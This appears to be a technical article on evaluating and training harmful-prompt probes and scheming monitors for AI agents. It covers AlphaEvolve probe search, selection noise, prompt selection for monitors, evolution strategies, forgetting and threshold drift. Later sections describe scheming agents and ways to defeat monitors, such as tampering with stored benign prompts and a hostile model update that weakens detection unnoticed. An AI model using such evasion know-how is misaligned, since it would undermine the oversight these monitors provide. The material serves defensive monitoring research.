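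People had also found this fix by hand. The early program was a MultiMax probe with a learned weight for each of its scores. The final program added gates that scale the token scores, used the lowest token score as well as the highest, and penalised large or overlapping weights. On public data sets with training and test inputs of the same kind, the final program and the attention probe both had a median AUROC of 0.983, so AlphaEvolve's probe was not better for every purpose.

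AlphaEvolve's final program also did not beat the best hand-made probes, whose test errors were 2.50% and 2.64%. When the developers repeatedly resampled their training runs to compare designs, the probe with windows in both training and use beat AlphaEvolve's program in 51% of the resamples, which is a tie. Three more false alarms on the 812 long ordinary prompts in the test set would raise a probe's error by more than the gap between 2.50% and 2.64%.

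AlphaEvolve's lead over the attention probe was more reliable, holding in over 96% of resamples, but it depended on the weights in the metric. Under an earlier version of the metric, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the attention probe's error was 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's was 0.96%. The attention probe missed 92% of long attacks at the threshold this version favoured, but this was only one of five attack sets and added very little to its error. The probe with windows in both training and use had a lower error than either, at 0.88%.

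### Climbing the evaluation noise

Fitness improved sharply early in the AlphaEvolve run, but the developers believe much of the gain was due to chance. A probe's error depends on its random starting weights, and some seeds happen to suit a particular weighted metric. A program with a lucky seed looks better than it is, and AlphaEvolve then bases later programs on it. The developers say the finished programs' improvement over the attention probe was smaller on the test data than the fitness curve had led them to expect.

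The size of the search makes such luck likely. If 2,500 programs are equally good and each measured error is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best will appear about 0.35 points better than average. The developers reduced the noise by training each candidate with several seeds. They also simulated simplified runs, in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error, to decide whether further noise reduction was worth the computation. Measuring the gain that remains still requires data not used in the search.

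The choice of metric also affects the size of the gain. The developers report that the run closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. On the final metric, the drop from 3.53% to 2.53% closes only 28% of that gap. The larger figure probably uses the weights from the search.

They ran into a different problem when they used AlphaEvolve to write attack prompts for testing the probes. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the scoring program counted missing responses as successful attacks. Counting them as failed attacks largely solved the problem. They advise starting with a small run, checking metrics that the search does not optimise, and finding out why those metrics lag behind before starting a larger run.

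### Seeds compared with architectures

Random seeds are the simplest thing to search over because the code does not change. The Gemini developers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The table compares the test errors of that seed, the seed with the median validation error, and the seed with the lowest test error.

| Design | Middle seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on test data |
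|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in training and use | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| AlphaEvolve, early program | 3.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Attention probe | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Across ten designs, choosing a seed lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average, but the median gain was only 0.3 points. Most of the average gain came from two designs that take the highest token score, because their results varied so much between seeds. For a linear probe that takes the highest smoothed score, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed.

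*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that architecture matters far more than seeds. It reports that the gap between the linear probe and the best architecture is more than 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. This comparison overstates the benefit of architecture search, because the averaging linear probe is a weak baseline that missed 99% of long attacks. Going from the attention probe to the windowed design lowers the median seed's error by 1.1 points, which is nearly four times the median gain from choosing a seed but only about 1.4 times the average gain.

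A second comparison, on the public data sets, has a similar problem. The paper finds that architecture matters about ten times as much as seeds, but it again uses its own linear probe as the baseline. That probe had a median AUROC of only 0.814, compared with 0.951 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The developers think the low score came from their training settings, which were tuned for much larger probes. Measured from the logistic regression, the gain from architecture is about 0.03, roughly three times the gain from the best seed. For developers with a reasonable baseline, it still makes sense to try architectures first, but the advantage is likely to be smaller than the paper's ratios suggest.

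The last column of the table shows that one of the 100 attention probes had a test error of 1.8%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chosen seed of every design. Choosing the best seed on the test data makes it look better than it is, but luck in the test sample is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.7 points. If the chosen attention probe caught every long attack and nothing else changed, its error would still be about 2.0%, so the best seed probably caught most of the long attacks. A validation set of short prompts could not reveal that, and ES on the same set would have had the same problem. Adding a few hundred long prompts to the validation set might have lowered the error more than any change to the search.

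### Cascades and classifier prompts

The Gemini developers also built a two-stage cascade, in which a language model classifies the messages whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Their metric lets them find the best two thresholds without trying every pair. They sort the messages by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then calculate, for every k, how the total weighted error would change if the probe cleared the k lowest-scoring messages instead, and do the same for flagging the k highest-scoring ones. These two choices don't affect each other, so combining the best value of each gives the pair of thresholds with the lowest error.

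The method works because the weighted error is a sum over messages. TPR at a fixed FPR is not such a sum, because each false alarm at one stage leaves fewer allowed at the other. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of messages, the combination had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the running cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the developers chose the best point using the test results.

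Changing the prompt for the language model helped less. The developers wrote eight alternatives to the prompt they had received from colleagues, some with extra instructions aimed at known mistakes and some much simpler. None had both a lower FPR and a lower miss rate than the original. Across the nine prompts, the miss rate rose roughly linearly as the FPR fell, much as it would if the developers had moved a threshold.

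### Choosing prompts for scheming monitors

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested prompt selection on a larger scale in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. An AI agent schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Their monitor is a language model that reads a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but not its private reasoning, and gives the record a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

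Real examples of scheming are rare, so Storf and colleagues had language models generate 2,000 records of agents at work, 1,000 from each of two programs, STRIDE and Gloom. Half of the records showed scheming. They selected monitors on these synthetic records and tested them on 7,500 others, in which agents used real software in isolated test environments. Automatic checks confirmed that half of these agents had carried out a hidden harmful task. About 49% of the agents assigned such a task did not complete it. The test set excludes them, so the results don't show how well the monitors detect failed attempts.

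The selection metric was partial AUC for FPRs below 20%, divided by 0.2 so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. An area on a logarithmic FPR axis was also considered, but it was found to be noisy and sensitive to its lower limit. Partial AUC is stable, but the 20% limit is loose. FPRs below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range, so a monitor that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still score 0.95.

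The partial AUC depended heavily on the form of the monitor's answer. On synthetic records, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a partial AUC of 0.27 when it answered yes or no, 0.50 when the researchers averaged five such answers, and 0.905 when it gave one score from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no monitor has only one operating point besides flagging no agents or all of them. If it flags 80% of scheming agents and 30% of honest ones, that point lies outside the range of false positive rates that the partial AUC covers, and the straight line leading to it gives a partial AUC of 0.27. Ten scores allow more thresholds, but even the highest threshold exceeds a strict limit on false positives if the monitor gives the top score to more than a few honest agents.

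Storf and colleagues then compared three ways of finding a prompt:

1. They scored 15 prompts, 12 written by language models and three by hand, with each of three monitor models, and kept the best of the 45 combinations.
2. They revised prompts by hand for up to three rounds. In each round they studied the errors, borrowed reasoning from monitors that had avoided them, wrote five variants and kept the one with the highest partial AUC on validation data.
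3. They ran two automatic optimisers. GEPA has a language model diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

The first method was enough. The best combination had a partial AUC of 0.866 on the test data when chosen on STRIDE and 0.853 when chosen on Gloom, though an appendix listing the recommended prompts gives 0.889 and 0.863. A one-sentence prompt that only asked for a suspicion score reached 0.735. Revising or automatically optimising the best of the 15 prompts generally left test performance the same or lowered it. The only significant gain came from revising by hand on STRIDE.

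The researchers attribute the falls to overfitting, since the later changes increasingly exploited quirks of the synthetic records. They also describe a "Whack-a-Mole" pattern, in which correcting one error tends to cause others because an instruction to be more suspicious of one kind of action changes how the monitor reads every record.

The study is weaker evidence against optimising the metric itself. Both automatic optimisers need a loss for each example, but partial AUC can only be calculated over a whole data set. Storf and colleagues therefore used a substitute loss based on whether each score fell on the correct side of 5, and they ran both optimisers with the smallest standard budget. The hand revisions did use partial AUC and mostly reached the same limit, which supports the conclusion, but the search was short, with three rounds of five variants.

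Revision can evidently produce real improvements when the first prompt is poor. Revising the one-sentence prompt by hand on Gloom raised its test result from 0.735 to 0.895, the highest in the study. This is slightly above the results of the prompts that the sweep selected, although the best of many test results is partly luck.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) reports a similar gain. Its search rewrites the description that determines when an AI system runs a safety check for users who may be under age, and keeps a new version only if it passes an evaluation. Across three runs of seven or eight proposals each, F1 rose by 7.7 points on validation data and by 7.2 on held-out data, from 0.768 to 0.841. The two gains are close, perhaps because a search over so few proposals is unlikely to select one that scored well by chance. Recall rose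 from 71.5% to 86.1% with hardly any loss of precision. But the selected versions triggered the check on 10% to 18% of the validation cases that didn't need it, so these results are not evidence about performance under a strict false-positive limit.

To test whether synthetic data caused the limit they had found, Storf and colleagues selected a monitor on 1,000 records of the same kind as the test data, with one round of revision. Its partial AUC was 0.81, no better than before. A mismatch between synthetic and real records is therefore unlikely to explain the limit on its own, although the 1,000 records covered only some of the test environments.

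### Fine-tuning the monitor instead

Storf and colleagues also trained a monitor's weights, in case prompts were limiting performance. They used an open model, Kimi K2.6, because the companies that offer fine-tuning of the other models rejected training data about scheming. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters on all 2,000 synthetic records, with 1 as the correct answer for an honest agent and 10 for a scheming one.

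On the roughly 6,700 test records short enough for this setup, fine-tuning gave a partial AUC of 0.907 (95% interval 0.897 to 0.916). The interval for the best of the 15 prompts was 0.897 to 0.917. Choosing that prompt had already raised partial AUC by 0.19 over the untuned monitor, and none of hand revision, GEPA or fine-tuning improved on it significantly.

The fine-tuning runs also show that minimizing a surrogate loss can worsen the metric. At the highest learning rate, the training loss fell by orders of magnitude, but after 80 steps about 87% of the validation scores were either 1 or 10. The monitor had learned to reproduce the exact answers in its training data and lost the intermediate scores on which partial AUC depends to rank uncertain cases. Storf and colleagues avoided this by choosing a learning rate 20 times lower and stopping when validation partial AUC peaked, after 20 of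 124 steps. They regard the result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do, and list training with a reward based on partial AUC among the methods not yet tried on this monitor.

### Published uses of evolution strategies on monitor weights

ES could optimise partial AUC in that setting, since it doesn't need a separate loss for each example. But as of October 2026, no published study appears to use ES to train the weights of a harmful-content classifier or an AI monitor on TPR at a fixed FPR. A company may have done so privately, or a paper may describe the same idea in other terms.

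*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evolutionary methods for attacking and defending AI systems, and finds that evolution rarely replaces ordinary training in defences. It usually works as an outer loop that selects training examples, architectures or settings, as AlphaEvolve did for the Gemini probes. The survey includes two methods that train neural-network controllers by ES under safety constraints, and one that evolves adapters to make a language model more helpful, harmless and honest. All three change the system that acts or answers, and none of the defences in the survey is a harm classifier or monitor with weights trained by ES.

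*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) optimises a detection metric directly, but only over a few parameters. It takes a weighted sum of several models' scores and uses a grid search to find the weights and threshold with the highest F1. If two models each give one of six possible scores, there are only 36 combinations, and a finite number of ways to divide them into attacks and harmless messages. A grid search can cover such a small problem well, so ES would add little.

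*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) trains all the weights of a guardrail, a model that screens messages in a live product. Each round starts with ordinary fine-tuning. The system then decides whether the guardrail is fit to deploy, based on its F1 on the newest type of attack and its largest drop in F1 on earlier types. A further stage applies GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used as a baseline for ESSA, with a reward that penalises misses more than false alarms and includes no FPR budget. This reward resembles the Gemini probes' weighted error, but it penalises misses more heavily and scores each message separately.

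Park and colleagues did use ES on a language model's weights and measured hits against false alarms, but the model was judging its own knowledge, and the fitness had no FPR limit either. The fine-tuning method they built on, from Qiu and colleagues, dates only from September 2025, which may partly explain why nobody has yet published the combination for large monitors. ES has been practical for probes for much longer, so a more likely reason for the absence there is that cross-entropy is quick and usually works well enough that developers look for improvements in the data and architecture first.

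## How runs fail and how to test the result

Developers who train a monitor with ES have no published run to compare theirs with, so they have to check for themselves whether it worked. A flat fitness curve is an obvious sign of trouble, but a run can also fail when the curve rises steadily, because the gains can come from chance or a faulty evaluation.

### Flat fitness

ES learns nothing when all the altered copies get the same score on the metric, so developers should log the share of mirrored pairs that tie at each step. If most pairs tie, developers can find the cause by comparing the copies' scores on individual messages. If these scores barely differ, σ is too small, and doubling it a few times should help. If they differ a lot but few messages cross the threshold, the metric is too coarse for the data set, and developers can add harmful messages or use the smooth tie-breaking term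 described earlier.

Some ties are normal. In the earlier example of 80 harmful messages, Cho and Han's formula gave a 35% chance of a tie. A step with one pair would leave the weights unchanged about a third of the time, but ten independent pairs would all tie in only about three steps out of 100,000. If ten pairs all tie at nearly every step, almost every pair is tying, and a larger population won't solve the problem. ES works with one pair on cross-entropy but often seems to need about 30 on right-or-wrong rewards. Cho and Han argue that this difference is largely due to reward design and normalisation rather than a need for large populations.

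Cho and Han found that z-scores made runs with very small populations fail, but Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, call z-scores a key ingredient of effective training. Population size probably explains the difference. Cho and Han's failures came from runs with two pairs, while Ba and colleagues used 32 random directions per step, which is enough to estimate a standard deviation.

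Z-scores can also hide flat fitness late in a run, because they keep the updates large even when the differences between copies are only noise. Developers should log the raw spread of fitness and stop the run when that spread shrinks to the level of the noise.

### Selection noise

Suppose developers have 100 detectors that all have a true TPR of 80%, and they measure each one on its own sample of 1,000 harmful messages. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.3 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring detector will have a measured TPR of about 83% but will catch only 80% of new harmful messages. This overestimate of about 3 points would be about 2 points for the best of ten detectors and 4 points for the best of 1,000.

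Choosing the best-scoring detector still helps if some detectors really are better. If the true TPRs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner appears to be 4.1 points above the average but is really 1.5 points above, so almost two thirds of its apparent lead is chance.

Scoring every detector on the same messages reduces this effect. A sample of unusually easy messages raises all 100 scores together without changing their order. Only messages the detectors disagree on can produce a false winner. If any two detectors disagree on 2% of the messages, the error in each detector's score that the others don't share is about 0.3 points instead of 1.3. The best of 100 then looks only 0.8 points better than the average detector.

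Chance gains add up when developers reuse the same messages in every round. Suppose they make 100 altered copies of the winner and score them on the same 1,000 messages. The winner keeps the 0.8 points it gained by chance, and the best new copy adds about 0.8 more. After five rounds, the measured TPR is nearly 4 points too high, even if no copy was better than the original. ES gains less from chance at each step because it moves towards a weighted average of the copies instead of jumping to the best one, but a run can have hundreds of steps.

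Selection noise shows up as a growing gap between fitness on the search set and the same metric on a check set of messages that the search has not used. Developers can limit it by replacing part of the search set during the run and stopping when the check-set score levels off. They can also save ten good versions and measure them again on new messages before choosing one. Where training depends on a random seed, they also need to retrain the winning design with new seeds, because a design can look good thanks to a lucky seed, as in the AlphaEvolve run on the Gemini probes.

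### Overfitting the benign messages near the threshold

Selection noise is worst for the few benign messages that set the threshold, because the search can raise TPR just by lowering their scores. If the search used 10,000 benign messages and a 0.1% false-positive budget, developers can check for this by applying the same threshold to 10,000 new benign messages. Without overfitting, they should see about 11 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 4.7, since both the threshold and the new count vary by chance. Chance could easily explain 15 false alarms, but 30 would show that the search had fitted those few messages.

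The best remedy is more benign data. It also helps to draw a random half of the benign set at each step and score every copy on that half, so that no single message sets the threshold throughout the run. Shire and Kim (2026) took a similar precaution in testing in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. With a 1% false-positive budget and 1,000 benign prompts, their threshold was near the tenth-highest score, so they reshuffled the prompts between the threshold and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results.

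Developers should also read the highest-scoring messages labeled benign before the search starts. Mislabeled harmful messages tend to be among them, and the search would train the detector to let them through.

### Flaws in the evaluation program

A search can also exploit mistakes in the program that computes the fitness. Typical signs are a sudden jump in fitness, or a gain that no other metric shares. Missing responses that counted as successful attacks caused trouble of this kind in the Gemini study. Developers can catch many such mistakes in advance by running the program on artificial detectors with known results:

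| Artificial detector | Correct TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Random scores | About 1% |
| The same score for every message | 0% |
| The true label as the score | 100% |
| The true label, but no score for half of the harmful messages | 50% |
| The length of the message | About 1%, unless length gives away the label |

The test in the last row checks the data as well as the program. If harmful messages in the search set are usually longer than benign ones, ES can raise the fitness by detecting length.

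Gao wrote 20 such test cases for the program that graded the monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. They include tied scores, thresholds with too little data behind them, and FPRs of zero that occur only because the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao also found that some earlier code flagged scores equal to the threshold, although the method should flag only scores above it. No test score was equal to a threshold, so the mistake had not changed any results.

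Another useful test is to repeat the complete run with shuffled labels. The detector then has nothing real to learn, so any rise in fitness on the search set shows how much the run can gain from chance and faults. If TPR at 1% FPR rises from 1% to 20% with shuffled labels, a 20-point gain with the real labels is not convincing. TPR should stay near 1% on separate messages whose labels are also shuffled. A higher value suggests a leak between the data sets or a fault in the program.

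### Good results at only one operating point

Optimizing TPR at a single FPR can degrade the rest of the ROC curve, because the objective doesn't measure it. Some loss is acceptable. Gao's refusal probe had a lower AUROC after training for FPRs up to 10%, but an operator with a 10% FPR budget never uses the curve above that point. Losses close to the budget are more serious, because the threshold in use will not give exactly the target FPR.

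Suppose the search has raised the scores of 30% of the harmful messages to just above the threshold, all within 0.1 of it. If the threshold later has to rise by 0.1 to keep false alarms within budget, TPR falls by 30 points. Developers can spot this by measuring TPR at half and at twice the budget, and by checking how many harmful messages score close to the threshold. A remedy is to use the area under the ROC curve from half to twice the budget, with the false-positive rate on a log axis, as the fitness instead of TPR at one point.

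### The dispute over forgetting

When the detector is a language model, ES can also damage abilities that the fitness does not measure. In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that ES causes more of this damage than GRPO. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

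Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. ES changed most of the weights, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged. Abdi and colleagues concluded that these large, widespread changes caused the forgetting, but they measured forgetting on only one model and one earlier ability. A version of the paper appeared at the ACL conference in July as *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

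Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained the distance as a random walk in the many directions that hardly affect the training task. Along those directions, an ES update is an average of N random numbers, with a variance of α²/N per weight at each step. After T steps with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is therefore

α²·T·d / N.

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps per task, 30 candidates per step and α = 0.00075. The formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO.

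Training had mixed effects on other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues ran ES for 300 steps per task instead of 100, accuracy was higher on the current task but dropped sharply on earlier ones.

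Cognizant AI Lab replied with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on 200 Countdown examples and tested it on six other tasks. In the run they describe in detail, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and then recovered. The lab's June 2026 summary, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting*, describes such losses as mostly temporary drift.

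Schweighofer and colleagues also proposed a remedy, anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values θ₀ after each ES update:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Here λ sets the strength of the pull. A second version moves each weight a fixed amount back toward its starting value, or resets it to that value if the remaining distance is smaller. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs, with the variation between runs in brackets.

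| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 candidates | +45.3 | −5.2 (4.7) |
| ES, 128 candidates | +48.6 | −0.6 (1.9) |
| ES, 256 candidates | +48.4 | +0.3 (1.8) |
| ES, 30 candidates, proportional pull | +43.8 | −1.0 (2.4) |
| ES, 30 candidates, fixed pull | +44.3 | −0.9 (0.6) |

The pull prevented about four fifths of the loss but lowered performance on Countdown by 1 to 1.5 points. It added 1% to 2% to the running time, while increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 128 takes more than four times as much computation.

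The random-walk formula helps explain why the pull works. If the pull removes a share c of the distance at each step, the drift levels off at about the distance that a run without the pull reaches after 1/(2c) steps. When c is 0.5%, 1/(2c) is 100 steps. To choose λ, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until accuracy on the target task matches that of plain ES.

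There is weaker support for the claim that the drift is mostly temporary. Across the three runs with 30 candidates, the final change on HellaSwag averaged −8.2 points, so at least one run ended at least that far below its starting accuracy. There is also no reason to expect a random walk to recover. The reply shows that GRPO can also forget, as it did after training on the logic task ProofWriter. But across a wider comparison of models and tasks, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO, which agrees with the January finding.

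How much a model forgets does not depend only on how far its weights move. With the pull, ES still moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, but the model's outputs on earlier tasks changed by a similar amount. Ba and colleagues found that a small share of larger weight changes produced the gains from ES, and that the rest of the drift left other abilities largely intact. They attribute the January result to overfitting on a small training set. That can't be the full explanation, because Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on 200 examples and removed almost all of the average loss by using more candidates.

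Pulling the weights towards their starting values can also help in gradient training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), this delayed or prevented the loss of what a model had learned in pretraining, and the model still learned the new behaviour.

Training a probe on a frozen language model doesn't cause forgetting, because the model stays unchanged. A language model that only classifies messages can get worse at arithmetic without harm to its task, but it still needs abilities that the search set may not test, such as reading less common languages, recognising encoded text or applying a revised content policy. Forgetting also matters if the same weights write the assistant's answers, or if developers keep retraining the detector against new attacks. In these cases, developers should measure TPR by language and attack type every 50 steps or so, and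 add the pull if any rate falls. Schweighofer and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, so whether the pull preserves safety behaviour is an open question.

### Testing the finished detector

A fair test needs data that the search has not used. Besides the training set for the starting detector, developers need four sets:

| Data | Purpose | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | Fitness | Every step |
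| Check set | Choosing σ, the stopping point and the version to keep | Occasionally during development |
| Threshold set, benign only | Setting the final threshold | Once per finished detector |
| Report set | Final TPR and FPR | Once |

Related messages should stay in the same set. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published benchmark on refusals also appeared in its training set. Removing them did not change the main conclusion, but an overlap that large could easily change which of two similar detectors scores higher.

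The threshold set has to be large enough for the budget. Suppose developers set the threshold at the highest of m benign scores. The chance that the true FPR exceeds a budget β is at most (1 − β)^m. To keep this chance at or below 5%, they need

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − β).

Gao gives a minimum of 59 independent benign cases for a 5% budget. For a 0.1% budget, the minimum is 2,995. A larger set allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. With 10,000 benign messages and a 0.1% budget, developers can use the fifth-highest score as the threshold. The eleventh-highest score would meet the budget on the sample, but the true FPR would exceed 0.1% more than half of the time. Using the higher threshold lowers TPR a little, and the report should state which rule the developers used.

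With fewer cases than the minimum, no threshold is safe. One of Gao's experiments, on web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent benign cases, so the monitor raised no alarms at all. Gao reported that the data could not support a threshold instead of presenting the result as an FPR of zero.

Operators run an alarm policy, which consists of a score, a rule for combining repeated scores, a threshold and an action such as blocking or review. The report should count false alarms in the unit that the action affects. For example, suppose a monitor meets a limit of 5% false alarms per attempt. If an agent makes ten attempts at each task and false alarms are independent, the monitor would interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless tasks.

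To compare the ES detector with a baseline, developers can compute a bootstrap interval, which shows how much the result depends on the particular messages in the test:

1. Draw a new sample from the threshold and report sets, with replacement, keeping related messages together.
2. Set each detector's threshold again on the new sample.
3. Record the difference in TPR between the two detectors, and each one's FPR.
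4. Repeat this 5,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Gao used a similar method to test whether internal activations improve a text-based monitor of high-stakes requests, but kept the thresholds fixed. The gain in TPR was 26 points at the 5% budget (interval 15 to 43) and 8 points at the 10% budget (interval −2 to 22), so the gain at 10% could have been chance. At very strict budgets, even a bootstrap interval is only a rough guide, because every resample reuses the same few high-scoring benign messages.

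The interval accounts for random variation in the messages but not in training, so developers should also run each method several times with different seeds. If the TPRs of single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and confirming a one-point gain would take many more runs. Developers should report every run, not just the best one.

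The baseline should be a detector trained on a surrogate loss with as much data, computation and tuning as the ES detector had. For a probe, 1,000 ES steps with 100 candidates each take 100,000 passes over the stored activations. A single gradient run cannot use that much computation well, so developers should divide it among runs with different settings and seeds, then choose the run with the highest TPR on the check set.

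Two published comparisons on Countdown show how much the baseline matters. On the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues found that ES scored 1.9 points higher than reinforcement learning. Abdi and colleagues got a similar score for ES, 15.2%, but reached 37.6% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which put ES 22.4 points behind. They suggest that differences in software, settings or evaluation may explain why their results differ from Qiu and colleagues'.

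Developers should keep some data sources entirely out of training and search, such as benign conversations from a different product or attacks from a different team. Random splits of one collection share its writing style, topics and labelling habits, so a detector can do well on the report set by learning those. Developers should also report results for each source separately.

Fixed test sets also can't show what happens when attackers adapt, so in the last stage people should try to defeat the detector. After each attempt, they should be told whether it was blocked and be allowed to rewrite the message and try again. The same testers should attack both the ES detector and the baseline, in random order and without knowing which is which. Developers can then compare how many attempts each success takes, counting an attempt as a success only if the message gets past the detector and would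 still get harmful help from the model. This test is especially important after a direct search on TPR, which may leave many harmful messages so close to the threshold that a small change in wording gets them through.

### Rechecking the operating point in use

Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail when conditions change. Gao set thresholds for agents under attack so that the FPR would, with 95% confidence, stay below 10%. In the test, two monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the thresholds, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been only about 0.2%. The code and thresholds had not changed, so the higher rates most likely came from a difference in the cases.

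The alarms were also spread unevenly across tasks. At the 5% budget, all the correct detections came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, as did both of the text-based monitor's false alarms. That monitor's FPR was 14.3% on Slack tasks but 2.7% overall. These counts are small, but they show that a monitor can meet its budget overall and still give one group of users too many false alarms.

Updating the language model that a probe reads can move the operating point much further. Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for an FPR of 1%. They then replaced the language model with a later version, without changing the probe or the threshold. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

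The largest rise in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with a version trained to follow instructions. The probe now gave most prompts higher scores, so TPR also rose, from 40% to 79%. Another Mistral update cut FPR to about a twentieth of its earlier value and lowered TPR from 74% to 37%.

AUROC barely reflected either change, falling by 0.006 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can push thousands of benign messages over a fixed threshold. In a wider set of 156 comparisons, a check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the harmful shifts.

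Eight of the ten rises occurred in the first nine comparisons, most of which involved replacing a base model with an instruction-following one. Later updates to models that already followed instructions usually caused less trouble, but Shire and Kim also presented the prompts differently in those comparisons, so the type of update may not explain the difference. With thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, the rate doubled or halved in six of the 18 comparisons, compared with 11 at the stricter budget. Strict budgets, for which direct training on the metric makes the most sense, therefore need the most frequent checks.

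Developers can do this check without new labels. They keep the benign prompts that set the original threshold, score them with the updated model and count how many exceed that threshold. In the wider set of comparisons, this count detected 94% of the harmful shifts and correctly cleared 89% of the other updates. Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons.

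A corrected threshold does not guarantee the old TPR, however. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, down from 40% before the update. Developers therefore also need to score a stored set of labelled harmful prompts, and retrain the probe if TPR has dropped too far. The same applies after ES training changes a language model's weights, because the inputs to every probe that reads the model change too.

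The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, the threshold allows ten false alarms. If an attacker replaces ten benign prompts with harmful ones that get very high scores, those ten use up the allowance, and the new threshold is above every benign score. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

An attacker who controls the model update can do more selective damage. In one experiment, such an attacker lowered detection for one of three targeted types of harm in three of five attempts without triggering the checks on AUROC or the estimated FPR. A private set of labelled harmful prompts of each type exposed the attack, but Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results, and the attacker had not tried to evade it.

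Stored prompts can't show whether users have started to write differently, so developers also need to watch live traffic. When harm is rare, a detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless messages should flag about 100 out of 100,000 messages a day, give or take 10, so developers should investigate a day with 200 flags. Reviewers can read a sample of the flagged messages to tell a wave of attacks from a rise in false alarms. A sudden fall to 50 flags is just as important, since the detector may have started to miss harmful messages.
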